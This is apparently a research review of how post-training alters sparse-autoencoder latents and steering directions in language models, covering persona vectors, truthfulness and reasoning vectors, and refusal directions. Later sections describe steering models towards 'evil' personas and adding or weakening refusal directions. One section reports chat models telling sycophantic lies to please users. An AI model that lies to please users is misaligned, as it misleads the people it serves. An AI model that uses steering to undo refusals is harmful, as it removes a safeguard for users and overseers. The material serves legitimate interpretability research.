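*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) found large changes in latents even where the activations looked almost unchanged. Chopra started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and used SAEs trained on that version, so the study measures further training of a post-trained model, not the step from base to chat. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on one task, using 2,000 training examples for three of them and only 50 for the tool-calling copy. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each copy and the original at the end of training, for the activations and for the list of latent values, using the largest SAEs (262,144 latents).

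| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These averages are well above the 0.9 cut-off that Galichin and colleagues used, so latents can change substantially outside the tokens they kept. The measure is also harder to dismiss as noise than IR because it accounts for each latent's strength, so a latent that barely crosses its threshold contributes very little.

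However, the cosine between activations may exaggerate their stability. Suppose that 90% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is the same on every token and unchanged by training. If the cosine between the remaining parts before and after training is only 0.6, the overall cosine is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. An SAE's offsets and thresholds can remove the constant component, leaving the part that changed. The contrast in the table may then be due more to whether each cosine includes the constant component than to sparse features. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would test this.

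In the copy trained to refuse, the similarity of the latents at layer 22 fell to 0.762 within the first 400 examples, and this fall was about four fifths of the eventual drop. The model may have learned quickly, or latents may respond this way to almost any early change in the weights. Training another copy on neutral text as a control would help to distinguish these explanations.

Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts mainly early layers. To find disrupted latents, Chopra computed the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each, and counted how many latents switched on or off. For every direction with an unusually high count, Chopra kept the ten latents that switched most often. Refusal training produced 30 such latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task produced more at layer 7 than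 at layer 22.

But the evidence for an early-layer signature of safety training is weak. The count depends on the procedure, which takes ten latents per direction, so 30 early latents against 10 late ones means three unusual directions against one, in a single training run. The table also shows no special early effect. At layer 7, refusal training changed the latents slightly less than mathematics training did, and it changed them more at layer 22. A language model that sorted the latents by their descriptions put only two of the 30 early ones in the safety category, and none of the ten late ones.

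### Whether the shifted latents matter for behaviour

Counting changed latents does not show whether the model relies on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this for mathematics in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (March 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another model that had already gone through post-training, on 817 worked problems and compared its latents at layer 25 before and after. Of the 28,672 latents, 100 accounted for a quarter of the total change. When they set latents to zero, starting with those that had changed most, accuracy on a mathematics test fell rapidly. Setting random latents to zero did little harm.

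Random latents are a weak control because most of a dictionary's latents are inactive on any given text, and setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. Latents that changed a lot on mathematics problems must be active on such problems either before or after training. The experiment may therefore show only that removing latents active during mathematics makes the model worse at mathematics. A better control would remove latents that were equally active on the same problems but had hardly changed, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe one.

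In another experiment, which bears more directly on feature drift, they gave the original model two worked solutions before each question and recorded which latents changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the original model must already have been able to change these shared latents in response to context. The overlap was similar for code (62) and health dialogue (57). The experiment still needs the same control for activity, because latents that are strongly active on a subject may change most under any disturbance.

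When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the overlap was substantially lower. They suspect this is because reinforcement learning provides no reference answers, which makes it harder to choose suitable examples for the prompt. The prompting result is therefore better evidence that supervised fine-tuning reuses existing latents than that reinforcement learning does.

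They also trained only a few added linear layers that took 3,000 selected latents as input at each of five depths. They selected the latents that the prompting method had predicted would change. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while the same procedure with random latents gave 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so training with the selected latents achieved about a third of that gain. This shows that existing latents carry information useful for learning the task, although the added layers could write new directions into the residual stream.

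### Changed strengths, new contexts and new features

The reweighting hypothesis is a related but different idea. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones, but they did not test this on individual latents.

Reweighting keeps the correlation between a latent's old and new activations high, while drift to new contexts lowers it. Suppose a latent's activations on three tokens are 2, 0 and 4 in the base model. Reweighting might turn them into 3, 0 and 6, so the latent responds more strongly to the same text. Drift to a new context might turn them into 2, 5 and 4. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found an average correlation of 0.958 between Mistral and its mathematics version, which fits reweighting, or little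 change of any kind. The low IR values suggest drift to new contexts, but they come from tokens selected for large changes, and with TopK even pure reweighting can push latents in or out of the top 100.

Feature drift also differs from reweighting in leaving little room for new features, but the tests by Galichin and colleagues cannot show whether post-training adds any. A base SAE has no latent for a direction that post-training adds, so it reconstructs that direction from its existing latents, and whatever they miss becomes error. If a new direction lies halfway between two perpendicular dictionary directions, a and b, the SAE can reconstruct it perfectly as 0.71a + 0.71b. A researcher would see two old latents become active in a new context and call it drift, although the chat model might treat the combination as one new concept.

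The measured errors are large enough that post-training could have created new features. An ER of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the SAE's remaining squared error is 30–70% as large as the squared change between the two models. The SAE would make some of that error on any activation, but some may reflect new directions. The experiments therefore show only that a base dictionary can express part of what post-training changes.

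### Whether a latent keeps its meaning in new contexts

Even if post-training only reuses old directions, a latent that becomes active in new contexts may no longer represent the same concept. Zhang and colleagues assume that latents usually keep their concepts through fine-tuning, citing Lieberum and colleagues, whose transfer tests measured reconstruction, not the meaning of individual latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, warns against inferring that latents keep their meaning from good reconstruction. In its theoretical analysis of a simplified linear autoencoder, adapting a dictionary can restore reconstruction without guaranteeing anything about how individual features are organised.

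Suppose a latent is active on descriptions of burglary in the base model and, after safety training, also on a request for help with picking a lock. The model may now connect the request with burglary, in which case the old label is still right. Safety training may instead have changed the direction's function, for example to signalling that the model should decline. Or the latent may be active only because its direction overlaps with a new one that the dictionary lacks. IR would be the same in all three cases.

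One way to test whether a latent has kept its meaning is to describe it using only text that activates it in the base model. A judge who knows only this description then predicts where the latent will be active in the chat model. The important tokens are those on which it is active only after post-training. If the judge predicts these as accurately as new examples from the base model, the meaning has probably survived. Chopra labelled latents from their activity before fine-tuning, as did Zhang and colleagues, but neither study checked whether the labels still fitted afterwards.

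The effects of steering need a separate comparison, because tuning can change how later layers respond to a direction. Researchers could add the same latent's direction to both models at the same relative strength. If this produces talk of burglary in the base model and refusals in the chat model, the direction has a different role after tuning, even if the latent is active on much the same text. The refusal experiments by Galichin and colleagues, covered in a later section, measure effects in the chat model but don't compare them with effects in the base model.

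Researchers should also repeat these tests with several SAEs trained on the same base model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with different random starting weights shared only 44–68% of their features, even after separating out the single direction that dominates the activations. A change in the meaning of one latent could therefore be a peculiarity of one SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one training run to the next, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned together did. These subspaces may be more reliable to compare than single latents, because a finding that post-training changed when the model uses a subspace would depend less on how one SAE divided it into latents.

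## Testing whether steering directions keep their effect after post-training

Steering experiments directly test a direction's effect on behaviour. A researcher extracts a direction from one model, the donor, and adds it to the residual stream of another, the recipient. If the recipient's behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction has transferred.

The size of the change means little without something to compare it with. A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the behaviour. The recipient's own vector, extracted from the recipient itself, shows how strongly it can respond to a direction for the trait. Dividing one effect by the other gives the share that survives transfer:

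share = (effect of the donor's vector) / (effect of the recipient's own vector)

To tell whether a steering direction has kept its effect or acquired a new one, a researcher also has to measure its effect in the model it came from.

### Persona vectors in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, taken after 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of pre-training. At each checkpoint, they extracted a vector for each trait from the third-person descriptions of Alex. They added these vectors to the final base model and to the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, the last of which is the released Instruct model. They sampled ten answers to each of 20 neutral prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The effect is the average score with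 steering minus the average score without.

After 4.2 billion tokens of pre-training, the model could not yet write coherent text, so no steering vectors could be extracted from it. By 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pre-training, the checkpoint's own vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness raised its scores for those traits by 10 to 17 points. Humour vectors took longer to have an effect, and even the final base model's own vector raised its humour score by only 5 points.

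The table compares the final base model's vector with each recipient's own vector, in points:

| Trait | Vector from | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | final base model | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Evil | recipient | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | final base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Sycophantic | recipient | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Humorous | final base model | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
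| Humorous | recipient | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

When steering the Instruct model, the base model's evil vector has 58% of the effect of the Instruct model's own evil vector. The figure is 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona vectors from pre-training remain effective after post-training. The evil and sycophancy results support this, but the loss is large. Part of the loss may come from the change of format, since the base vectors come from stories about Alex and the post-trained models answer users in a chat template. Extracting a vector from the Instruct model with the same stories would show how much of the loss is due to format.

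They also conclude that post-training suppresses these personas mainly during DPO. The base model's evil vector lost about half its effect between fine-tuning and DPO, and reinforcement learning then changed the effect little. The impoliteness vector followed the same pattern, with an effect of 20.0 points after fine-tuning, 10.3 after DPO and 9.6 after reinforcement learning, but the drop for sycophancy was small.

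The recipients' own vectors weakened as well. The base vector for evil had 74% of the effect of the recipient's own vector before DPO and 73% after it. DPO therefore seems to have made the model harder to steer towards evil with any vector, without making the base model's direction less suitable. These percentages are rough because the effects vary a lot between extractions. For example, the base model's sycophancy vector had an effect on its own checkpoint of 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion and 14 at 3 trillion.

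The table omits impoliteness because the base vectors and the recipients' own vectors were added at different layers and strengths. The impoliteness results show why a recipient's own vector can be a poor standard. After fine-tuning, the model's own vector raised its impoliteness score by only 2.5 points, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that fine-tuning suppressed the trait. But the base model's vector, added at a later layer and with more strength, raised the same model's score by 20.0 points, about twice its effect in the later versions. The fine-tuned model could evidently still respond to an impoliteness direction, so its own vector may have had little effect because it was a poor vector or was added at a poor layer.

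### How much the earliest vectors do

The earliest usable vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors, an angle of about 73 degrees. This is well above chance, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0, but most of each early vector is orthogonal to the final one.

Two steering vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still have similar effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from the final base model in three ways, using descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and narrated stories. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but on the description prompts they raised the evil score by 11.2, 8.8 and 7.7 points respectively. One model at one checkpoint can therefore have several different directions that all make its text more evil, which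 makes a cosine of 0.3 between checkpoints less surprising.

The early vectors transferred to the Instruct model, but how well depended on the trait. For sycophancy, vectors from the first 100 billion tokens raised the score by 2.8 to 7.9 points, compared with 7.1 for the final base vector. For evil, they raised it by 0.09 to 3.4 points, compared with 11.3 for the final base vector. Impoliteness vectors had no statistically reliable effect until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pre-training, and humour vectors moved the score by less than half a point until then. The claim that very early directions still steer the finished model is therefore well supported only for sycophancy.

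All the early evil effects were statistically significant, even the one of 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. Significance here means that the score rose consistently across prompts, which can happen without noticeably changing the answers. The validation of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also little help with changes this small. Human raters agreed with it on 91% of pairs, but in every pair it had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70.

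The controls also don't show whether an effect of one or two points in the Instruct model is specific to the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested random vectors, and vectors computed from the same texts after shuffling the "trait" and "opposite" labels. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls, which never raised the evil score. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something specific to each trait, but all these tests steered the checkpoint that had supplied the vector. To interpret such a small effect in the Instruct model, a researcher would need to know what a random vector does in that model at a strength of more than half the average activation length.

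Another useful control would be to add the final base vector at reduced strength. If an early vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one, adding it at strength 0.55 adds only 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 along the final direction. If the final vector at strength 0.17 had the same effect, the rest of the early vector would contribute nothing. If its effect were weaker, the early vector would contain another working direction for the trait that the final vector does not capture.

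A vector's content can also change while its label stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil texts behind each vector by motive, using a scheme from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Harm as a means to an end was common throughout, but sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more frequent early in pre-training. Early and late evil vectors may therefore push a model towards somewhat different kinds of evil, which a single score cannot distinguish.

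### A second model family

The experiment was repeated on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data, whose first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of its pre-training). Vectors from the final base model raised the Instruct model's scores by 29.8 points for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness, slightly more than they raised the final base model's scores. However, the vectors used in the Instruct model were much stronger. The impoliteness vector was 0.70 times the average activation length in the Instruct model, compared with 0.15 times in the base model, and the sycophancy vector was 0.5 times, compared with 0.2. Since the effects were similar despite this difference, the Instruct model may be considerably less sensitive to these directions.

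The evil vectors transferred badly to the Instruct model. The final base vector raised the evil score by 14.0 points in the base model but by only 4.5 in the Instruct model, even at 1.5 times the strength. No checkpoint's evil vector raised the Instruct model's score by more than 9.2 points. For sycophancy and impoliteness, vectors from roughly the first tenth of pre-training had much less effect than most later ones. The Apertus results therefore support the finding that late base vectors can steer a post-trained model, but they give little support to the idea that the earliest ones steer it well.

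Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model, a hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training brings out one of them. They add that the Assistant, the character a chat model normally plays, is probably a combination of traits from pre-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied the Assistant's direction in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), but the OLMo-3 experiments did not use that direction. Steering an Instruct model towards evil shows that it can still produce another character, but does not show whether its usual character is made of directions from pre-training. Testing that would require finding the Assistant's direction in the base model and removing it from the chat model.

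### Truthfulness and factual knowledge

Directions for factual truth transfer much better than those for personas. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a truthfulness direction as the difference in means between true and false statements. They did this for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version. The three directions had high cosine similarity. Du and colleagues also report that Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found similar steering vectors for answering multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

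Du and colleagues first tested whether the base direction could still classify statements as true or false. They extracted it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The sets covered subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. On the Instruct model's activations, the base direction was right 81–99% of the time. It beat the Instruct model's own direction on three of the six sets and never trailed it by more than 2.3 percentage points.

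They then used the direction to change the model's answers. Each prompt contained four labelled examples and a new statement, and the model had to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of steering was

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". If steering moves D from −0.80 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.80, or 0.8. An effect of 1 would make the model completely certain of the wrong answer. A matching formula covers true statements that steering turns false.

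In Llama's Instruct model, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the model's own direction between 0.62 and 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on any set of statements, and in Mistral 7B by at most 0.02. The base direction often scored slightly higher than the model's own, perhaps only because the base vector was longer. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so a longer one would have changed the activations more. Scaling both to the same length would rule this out.

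The persona vectors kept less of their effect than the truthfulness directions, between 13% and 58% in OLMo-3. This may be because post-training directly changes how evil, flattering or funny an assistant is, but probably does little to change whether it treats Seattle as an American city. The difference may also come from the tests. Du and colleagues gave every model the same kind of prompt and measured a choice between two words, while the persona experiments moved from stories to chat and scored whole answers. Nobody has separated these explanations, for example by testing a truthfulness direction on free answers in a chat template.

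Factual knowledge transfers more easily forward than backward. To see where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues ran it on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"). They then used activation patching, replacing one activation in the false run with the activation from the same layer and token in the true run. If the model then favours "TRUE", that activation carries information about the fact.

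In each model, the important activations were on the city, the country and the last token. The maps for base Llama and its Instruct version were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. This measure is coarse because it sets every value in the lower half of the range to zero, but the main locations almost certainly match.

Patching from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones, which the base model cannot use. However, patching copies over the whole activation, including post-training changes unrelated to the fact, and the base model's later layers might fail because of those changes. Patching only the difference between the true and false activations would better test whether the representation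 of the fact itself is new.

### Sycophantic lies after post-training

Even when factual truth transfers well, post-training may still affect other kinds of honesty. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied lies told to please a user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with the biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie, and compared these cases with ones in which the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

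They then trained linear probes, which classify activations by how far they lie along one direction, on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, and tested the probes on the sycophantic lies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but fell to 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other falsehoods were also less similar in the chat models.

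This result is compatible with the findings on factual truth, because Du and colleagues compared one kind of truth across models, while Ying and colleagues compared several kinds within each model. The direction for factual truth could stay the same while the direction for sycophantic lying moved away from it. A lie detector built from facts in the base model might then still work on facts in the chat model but miss more sycophantic lies. It would have missed many of them in the base model too, since a score of 0.74 is poor.

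The change is also less robust in other models. In two Qwen2.5 models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues trained the probes with much stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a probe from relying on small details of the training data. They suggest that the separation could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. So far, this is only a correlation. There would be evidence of a cause if moving the directions back together made the model less sycophantic.

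Their study also shows that ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to transfer. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, and cosine similarity counts them all equally. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

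In Llama 3.3 70B, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The persona study reports ordinary cosines, so the relationship along the directions that matter could be closer or more distant than its figure of 0.3 suggests. Computing the weighted version with the post-trained model's covariance would be easy.

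However, the weighted cosine predicts only how well a direction classifies activations. Ying and colleagues found a direction that detected falsehood across all their datasets. When used to steer Llama 8B, this direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while most directions for a single kind of truth slightly increased it. A probe that transfers perfectly may therefore be useless for steering.

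### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

The vectors so far come from differences between averages. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) instead trained theirs by reinforcement learning. They froze all of a model's weights, added a vector of zeros after every layer, and adjusted only these vectors to earn more reward on mathematics problems. They then moved the trained vectors to related models and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They scored each transfer on a scale where 1 means the borrowed vectors improved the recipient as much as vectors trained on that model did, and 0 means no improvement.

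| Model family | Base vectors in the instruct model | Instruct vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In all three families, forward transfer worked better than backward transfer. One possible explanation is that training gives the vectors only what their own model lacks. An instruct model can already lay out a solution, so its vectors don't need to supply that skill. A base model's vectors may need to, and would then contain more that another model could use. If so, the asymmetry comes from what each set of vectors contains, and is weak evidence about whether the two models represent reasoning differently.

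Transferred vectors can also make a model perform worse. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version specialised in mathematics, gave the ordinary base model 0.74 of the gain it got from its own vectors. In the instruct model they scored −0.34, which means it did worse with them than without any vectors.

The mechanism may be something simpler than better reasoning. In a separate experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and got more than half of the improvement from full training. The vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the answer without the vector raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step".

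Models in one family share a vocabulary, so a vector that makes a particular opening word more likely would probably transfer between them even if they reasoned quite differently. Opening words are unlikely to explain all of the transfer, because the experiment used vectors at every layer, and those at earlier layers work differently from those at the last. Starting each recipient model's answers with the same word would show how much of the transfer opening words explain. Until someone does this, the scores are better evidence that useful adjustments transfer than that a direction for reasoning does.

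### A base direction that works only after tuning

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that post-training can give a base model's direction a new effect. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fine-tuned on solutions written by a larger reasoning model.

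Ward and colleagues collected 300 solutions from the reasoning model and used GPT-4o to mark where the solutions backtracked. They computed a difference in means at layer 10, using activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each marked point. This window usually fell at the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector could capture what leads up to backtracking and not just the word "Wait". They made one vector from the reasoning model's activations and another by running the base model on the same texts. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

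They added each vector to each model and counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared:

| Vector from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | no backtracking | more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | no backtracking | more backtracking |

The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector induced backtracking in the base model. Whether steering worked therefore depended almost entirely on which model received the vector.

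Several controls support this result. In the reasoning model, the base vector produced much more backtracking than the average activation, random noise, a stretched version of the existing activations, or vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step. Random noise had some effect, which suggests that this model backtracks fairly easily when disturbed. Later layers must turn the base vector into backtracking, because the vector does not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait". When Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, the result did not favour those words.

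The most natural explanation is therefore that later layers use the direction differently after fine-tuning. Suppose that the direction represents something like "this approach is in doubt", and that the base model computes it when it processes a solution that is about to change course, but nothing in its later layers connects doubt with backtracking. Fine-tuning could then build that connection without creating a new representation of doubt. Doubt is a guess, as Ward and colleagues did not find a clear meaning for the direction. It was active through much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. They suspect that it is one of several signals that the model combines.

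A simpler possible explanation for the base model's failure to respond is that the count covers only two words, both typical of reasoning models. It would miss doubt expressed in other ways, such as "this may be wrong". A judge looking for any kind of doubt or change of plan would test the base model more fairly. Another possible explanation is that the base model showed the direction while reading solutions written by the reasoning model, but may seldom or never reach the same state when writing its own.

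Combining the two models would test downstream use more directly. They have the same architecture, so a researcher could run the base model's first ten layers, add the vector, and then run the reasoning model's remaining layers. If this hybrid backtracked and the reverse combination did not, the change would have to be in the later layers. Swapping one layer at a time could then narrow down where fine-tuning connected the vector to backtracking. Such repurposing has only been studied in one pair of models, and repeating the experiment on others would also show how common it is.

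The backtracking result means that auditing a steering direction only in the base model is not enough, because the direction may control a behaviour after post-training that it did not control before. For the same reason, a base-model direction that produces a behaviour in the tuned model does not show that the base model could already produce it. The persona experiments do provide evidence of this for evil and sycophancy, because those vectors had the same kind of effect in the base model as they did later.

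## The refusal direction, where the evidence conflicts

Safety training adds refusal more plainly than any other behaviour, so refusal is the hardest test of the idea that post-training reuses what a base model already contains. The published results seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Some researchers found that the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model (backward transfer), while others found that the base model's refusal direction hardly works in the chat model (forward transfer). Any account of what safety training does has to explain both findings.

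The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which computed it as the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests. An appendix reports that base models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts also separate along the chat model's direction. A base model therefore carries information about harm along this direction before any safety training, though it may not use that information to refuse.

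### The chat model's direction in the base model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, challenged the common assumption that models don't learn to refuse until fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the corresponding chat models.

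Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and one from its chat version, and added each direction to the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, either direction raised the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and both could make it refuse harmless requests. The refusals differed slightly in wording. They conclude that, in these two models, chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that the base model already has.

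However, the base versions of Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 may not strictly be base models, because both were released after ChatGPT and their pre-training text may contain its refusals. Commenters on the post added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen1.5, included instruction examples and text written by Qwen1.5 models. If Qwen1.5's data was similar, finding the refusal direction in its base version would partly mean that some safety training had already happened during pre-training.

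LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data was collected before ChatGPT came out. It too refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Refusal directions could still induce refusals in the base model, but the base model's own direction often produced what *Base LLMs refuse too* calls incompetent refusals, in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Transfer between the two versions was also less reliable than in Qwen and Gemma. LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so the age of its data is not the only possible reason for these differences.

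In a later check, Pythia 12B, which was trained only on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a preamble describing a chat between a user and a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these were incompetent refusals. Nothing in the preamble is about refusing, which suggests that a base model can learn from ordinary text that assistants turn some requests down. But without the refusal rate on harmless requests under the same preamble, it is hard to tell whether Pythia was reacting to harm or declining everything.

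### The base model's direction in the chat model

To test forward transfer, Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and token position, and kept the one that worked best in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained versions. They added the directions while the models answered 100 harmless prompts, and the table shows how often the answers began with a refusal.

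| Model receiving the direction | Nothing added | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Not counting refusals that occurred anyway, the base model's refusal direction had 8% of the effect of the model's own direction in Llama Instruct, 10% in Gemma and 37% in Qwen. The truthfulness directions from the same study were almost as effective after transfer.

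The base vectors' short length is unlikely to explain their failures in Llama Instruct and Gemma, although Du and colleagues did not rescale them here either. Interventions that weaken refusal do not depend on the vector's length, and the base direction still weakened refusal far less than the model's own direction in those two models, though it came close in Qwen.

The low cosine similarity in Llama is harder to interpret because the three directions, though all from layer 11, came from different token positions near the end of the prompt, and the base model had a plainer template than the others. Activations on different tokens carry different information, so the directions might have differed somewhat even if training had changed nothing. In Gemma, both directions came from the same layer and position, and transfer still failed.

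The model with only supervised fine-tuning is the exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the model inclined to refuse, and that DPO may have reduced this inclination in the Instruct model. But the fine-tuned model comes from Tülu 3, a separate project that trained the same base model on its own data, so it is not an earlier stage of Llama Instruct. Differences in training data could also explain why the two models respond differently. Another possibility is that adding almost any large vector makes the fine-tuned model refuse, which could be tested with random vectors of the same length.

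The refusal direction from the Tülu model made Llama Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, even though different projects trained the two models. The direction from their shared base model did not work in Llama Instruct. The refusal direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a single training run. Either something in the base model biases later training towards a particular direction, or training on similar examples of refusal produces similar directions.

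Du and colleagues describe refusal directions as transferring backward but not forward. They tested only forward transfer themselves and rely on *Base LLMs refuse too* for the backward result. The comparison is reasonable because both studies include Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. However, the backward experiments used an adjustable steering strength and the forward ones a fixed strength, which could exaggerate the asymmetry. Repeating both with the same prompts and a range of strengths would show how large the asymmetry is.

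### Which of the dictionary's latents make up the direction

Galichin and colleagues studied refusal at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE trained on the base model. They recorded activations on the last token before the answer and ranked the latents by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. From each ranking they took the top latents and looked for the weighted sum of their directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

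| Latents used | Cosine, chosen on base activations | Cosine, chosen on chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues added a direction built from each set to the chat model. The direction from chat-selected latents made the model refuse harmless prompts about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the direction from base-selected latents. They conclude that refusal comes from feature drift, in which safety training makes existing features active on harmful requests.

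The experiment shows that directions in a base model's dictionary are enough to produce refusal in the chat model, but it is weaker evidence that training added nothing new to refusal. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). By chance, 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would account for less than 3%. About three quarters is still unexplained, and some of that could be a direction that training added.

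The small overlap between the two sets also has more than one possible cause. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, while the base model received it followed by a line break, so the activations come from different tokens in different contexts. A latent can also drop out of the top 64 and still be active. Galichin and colleagues treat refusal as absent from base models, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B refuses many harmful requests when the prompt resembles a conversation. Running the base version of Gemma 2 2B on such a prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

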